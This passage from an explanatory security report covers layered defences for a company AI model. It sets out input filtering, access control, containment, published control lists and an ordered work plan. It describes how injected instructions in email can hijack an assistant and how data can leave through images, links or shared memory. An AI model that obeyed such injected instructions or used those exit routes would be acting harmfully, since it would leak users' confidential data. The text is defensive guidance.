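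Searching for general patterns, such as phone numbers, is less reliable than searching for known key formats. If office prompts resembled the web text that Subramani and colleagues searched, nearly four in five phone number alerts would be false. The real rate will differ, so the company should test the scanner on its own text before letting it block anything. Blocking is justified when text matches a known key format, but a warning is better for uncertain matches because the employee can check the text.

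Retention limits reduce the damage if someone later breaks into the provider's systems. If staff send 200 confidential prompts a day, a provider that keeps them for a year holds 73,000, while one that keeps them for 30 days holds 6,000. The limit doesn't help with prompts that the provider has already used for training. Storing less also limits the damage if someone breaks into the company's own logs. *Input threats*, part of the OWASP foundation's AI security guide, recommends recording identifiers and fingerprints of retrieved passages instead of their text.

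Narrower permissions can reduce what an employee is able to paste, but a sales manager still needs the customer list for work. The sandbox around the company's assistant has no effect because the employee is using a different program.

### Can one layer replace another?

One layer can replace another only under the conditions below.

| Replacement | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering for data-access control | Fixed rules restrict requests to data that every user may read. | The system holds anything that only some users may read. |
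| Input filtering for containment | Fixed rules cover every action the agent can take, including its arguments and destinations. | The agent can run code or write free text to outsiders. |
| Data-access control for input filtering | The agent has no private data, so an injected instruction has nothing to steal. | A code flaw lets the attacker get around the access rules. |
| Data-access control for containment | The agent can read only public data and holds no keys. | A user's prompt contains something confidential. |
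| Containment for input filtering | The agent has no network access or other route out, including images, links and memory shared with later sessions. | A permitted route can carry an attacker's data, or the harm is a false answer. |
| Containment for data-access control | Each sandbox holds only data that all of its users may read. | Two users with different permissions share a sandbox. |

In most of the successful cases, the condition removes the problem the missing layer would have solved. For example, an assistant with no private data doesn't need a rule about who may read private data. The sales manager's assistant meets none of these conditions for an entire request, but it can meet some of them for part of one, such as when the company has outside communication turned off.

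The last replacement is also only partial. If the company gives every employee a separate sandbox, somebody still has to carry out data-access control earlier, by deciding which files go into each one.

Only the answer on whether containment can replace input filtering has direct support from experiments. The tests on four open-source agents provide a counterexample to the idea that containment can replace access control, and the other four answers rest on theory. An injection classifier can't replace access control or containment, because both have to work when the classifier is wrong.

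### Published lists of controls

Google, OWASP and the US standards agency NIST all publish guidance that matches controls to risks. Google's *Controls*, a page of its Secure AI Framework, links each technical control to the risks it is meant to address. It lists prompt injection as the only risk for input validation, which fits the finding that filters do nothing to prevent over-broad reads. It links agent permissions to data disclosure and unwanted actions but not to prompt injection, which also fits, because narrow permissions limit what an injected prompt can achieve but don't stop the injection itself.

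Other parts of Google's list fit the incidents less well. The list has no separate control for sandboxes or outgoing traffic, although many of the disclosed attacks succeeded because data could leave the system. It links application access management to denial of service and reverse engineering rather than to data disclosure, yet a sign-in requirement would have protected DeepSeek's database. Google also recommends user approval for actions an agent takes on someone's behalf, and links this to data disclosure. Anthropic's experience with approval fatigue suggests that this control will be less effective if requests are frequent.

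The page gives no evidence that any control works, and it lists the controls together even though the evidence for them varies widely. A company that used the list as a checklist might give an injection filter as much credit as a narrow permission.

OWASP recommends rate limits for many attacks that work through a model's inputs. These limits help when one attacker repeatedly targets one account, but a per-user limit doesn't stop a malicious email sent to many inboxes, because each employee's assistant reads it only once. The cap on total use that OWASP also suggests wouldn't stop it either, because the assistants would be reading mail at their normal rate.

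OWASP is more open than Google about the limits of monitoring. It says that monitoring depends on complete logs and that an automatic response may disrupt legitimate work. Its claim that blocking can reduce an attack's impact to zero applies only when the system detects the attack with enough confidence, and OWASP doesn't say how often that happens.

OWASP's separate list gives developers ten risks to consider, but a risk on that list may not correspond to a single control. In Shifat and colleagues' sample, five of the 18 advisories labelled prompt injection also involved command injection, and four involved cross-site scripting. In such cases the developer should fix the faulty code, even though the label suggests a prompt filter.

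NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. Natanzi and Tang say that this taxonomy and OWASP's list have given practitioners a common vocabulary. The NIST taxonomy is organised around attacks, so it is less useful for the salary spreadsheet or the pasted customer list, where nobody is attacking.

### An order of work for the example company

Natanzi and Tang suggest judging a deployment by its exposure, how easy an attack would be, the possible impact, the maturity of the defences, and whether anyone could reconstruct what happened. They give no formula for combining these factors. The example company's assistant searches private documents and also handles email and the web. For assistants that do the first job, they prioritise controls including logging and access control before retrieval. For those that do the second, the priorities include narrowly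 scoped tools and human confirmation.

The company doesn't know how often each failure will happen, so it can't calculate the best order to address them in. It can start with failures that need no skilled attacker and have a cheap, exact fix.

| Step | Work | Main failures addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every database and log store that outsiders can reach, require a sign-in, and remove each one from the public internet. | Exposed service |
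| 2 | Replace the company-wide service account with each user's own permissions, and limit searches to folders that their owners have reviewed. | Over-broad read, injected instruction |
| 3 | Choose an approved chat service, set a short retention period, and don't train models on customer data. | User disclosure, memorised data |
| 4 | Move keys out of the assistant's reach, block outside images and links in answers, and turn off outside communication before the assistant opens private data. | Reachable secret, injected instruction |
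| 5 | Update the document converter, add a path check and run it in a sandbox. | Code flaw |
| 6 | Check the owner of each cached record before showing it. | Cross-user mix-up |
| 7 | Test an injection classifier and an outbound scanner on the company's own text. | Injected instruction, user disclosure |

Step 1 comes first because anyone who finds an open database can copy it at once, and closing it may take only an afternoon. Step 2 deals with mistakes that could happen on any working day and reduces the data a hijacked assistant can take. Step 3 costs little beyond the subscription, and keeping data out of a model is much easier than removing it later.

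Step 4 provides more protection against a malicious email than steps 1 to 3, but it is harder to do without breaking the assistant. The company would have to redesign requests that mix private documents with web pages, and employees would notice the restrictions. If the assistant will read outside email from its first day, the company should keep it from sending anything out until step 4 is finished.

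The classifier comes last because its benefit is the least certain and its false alarms take staff time. If the provider includes one at no extra cost, the company should switch it on from the start but not relax any other control because of it. Side channels aren't in the table because the company can do little about them except ask the provider how it pads traffic and separates caches.

Other companies might need a different order. A company that buys a hosted assistant can leave most of steps 5 and 6 to the provider, but should ask how the provider handles them. If a company builds its own assistant from open-source packages, it should do step 5 right after step 1, because most of the recorded flaws in such packages are ordinary code defects.
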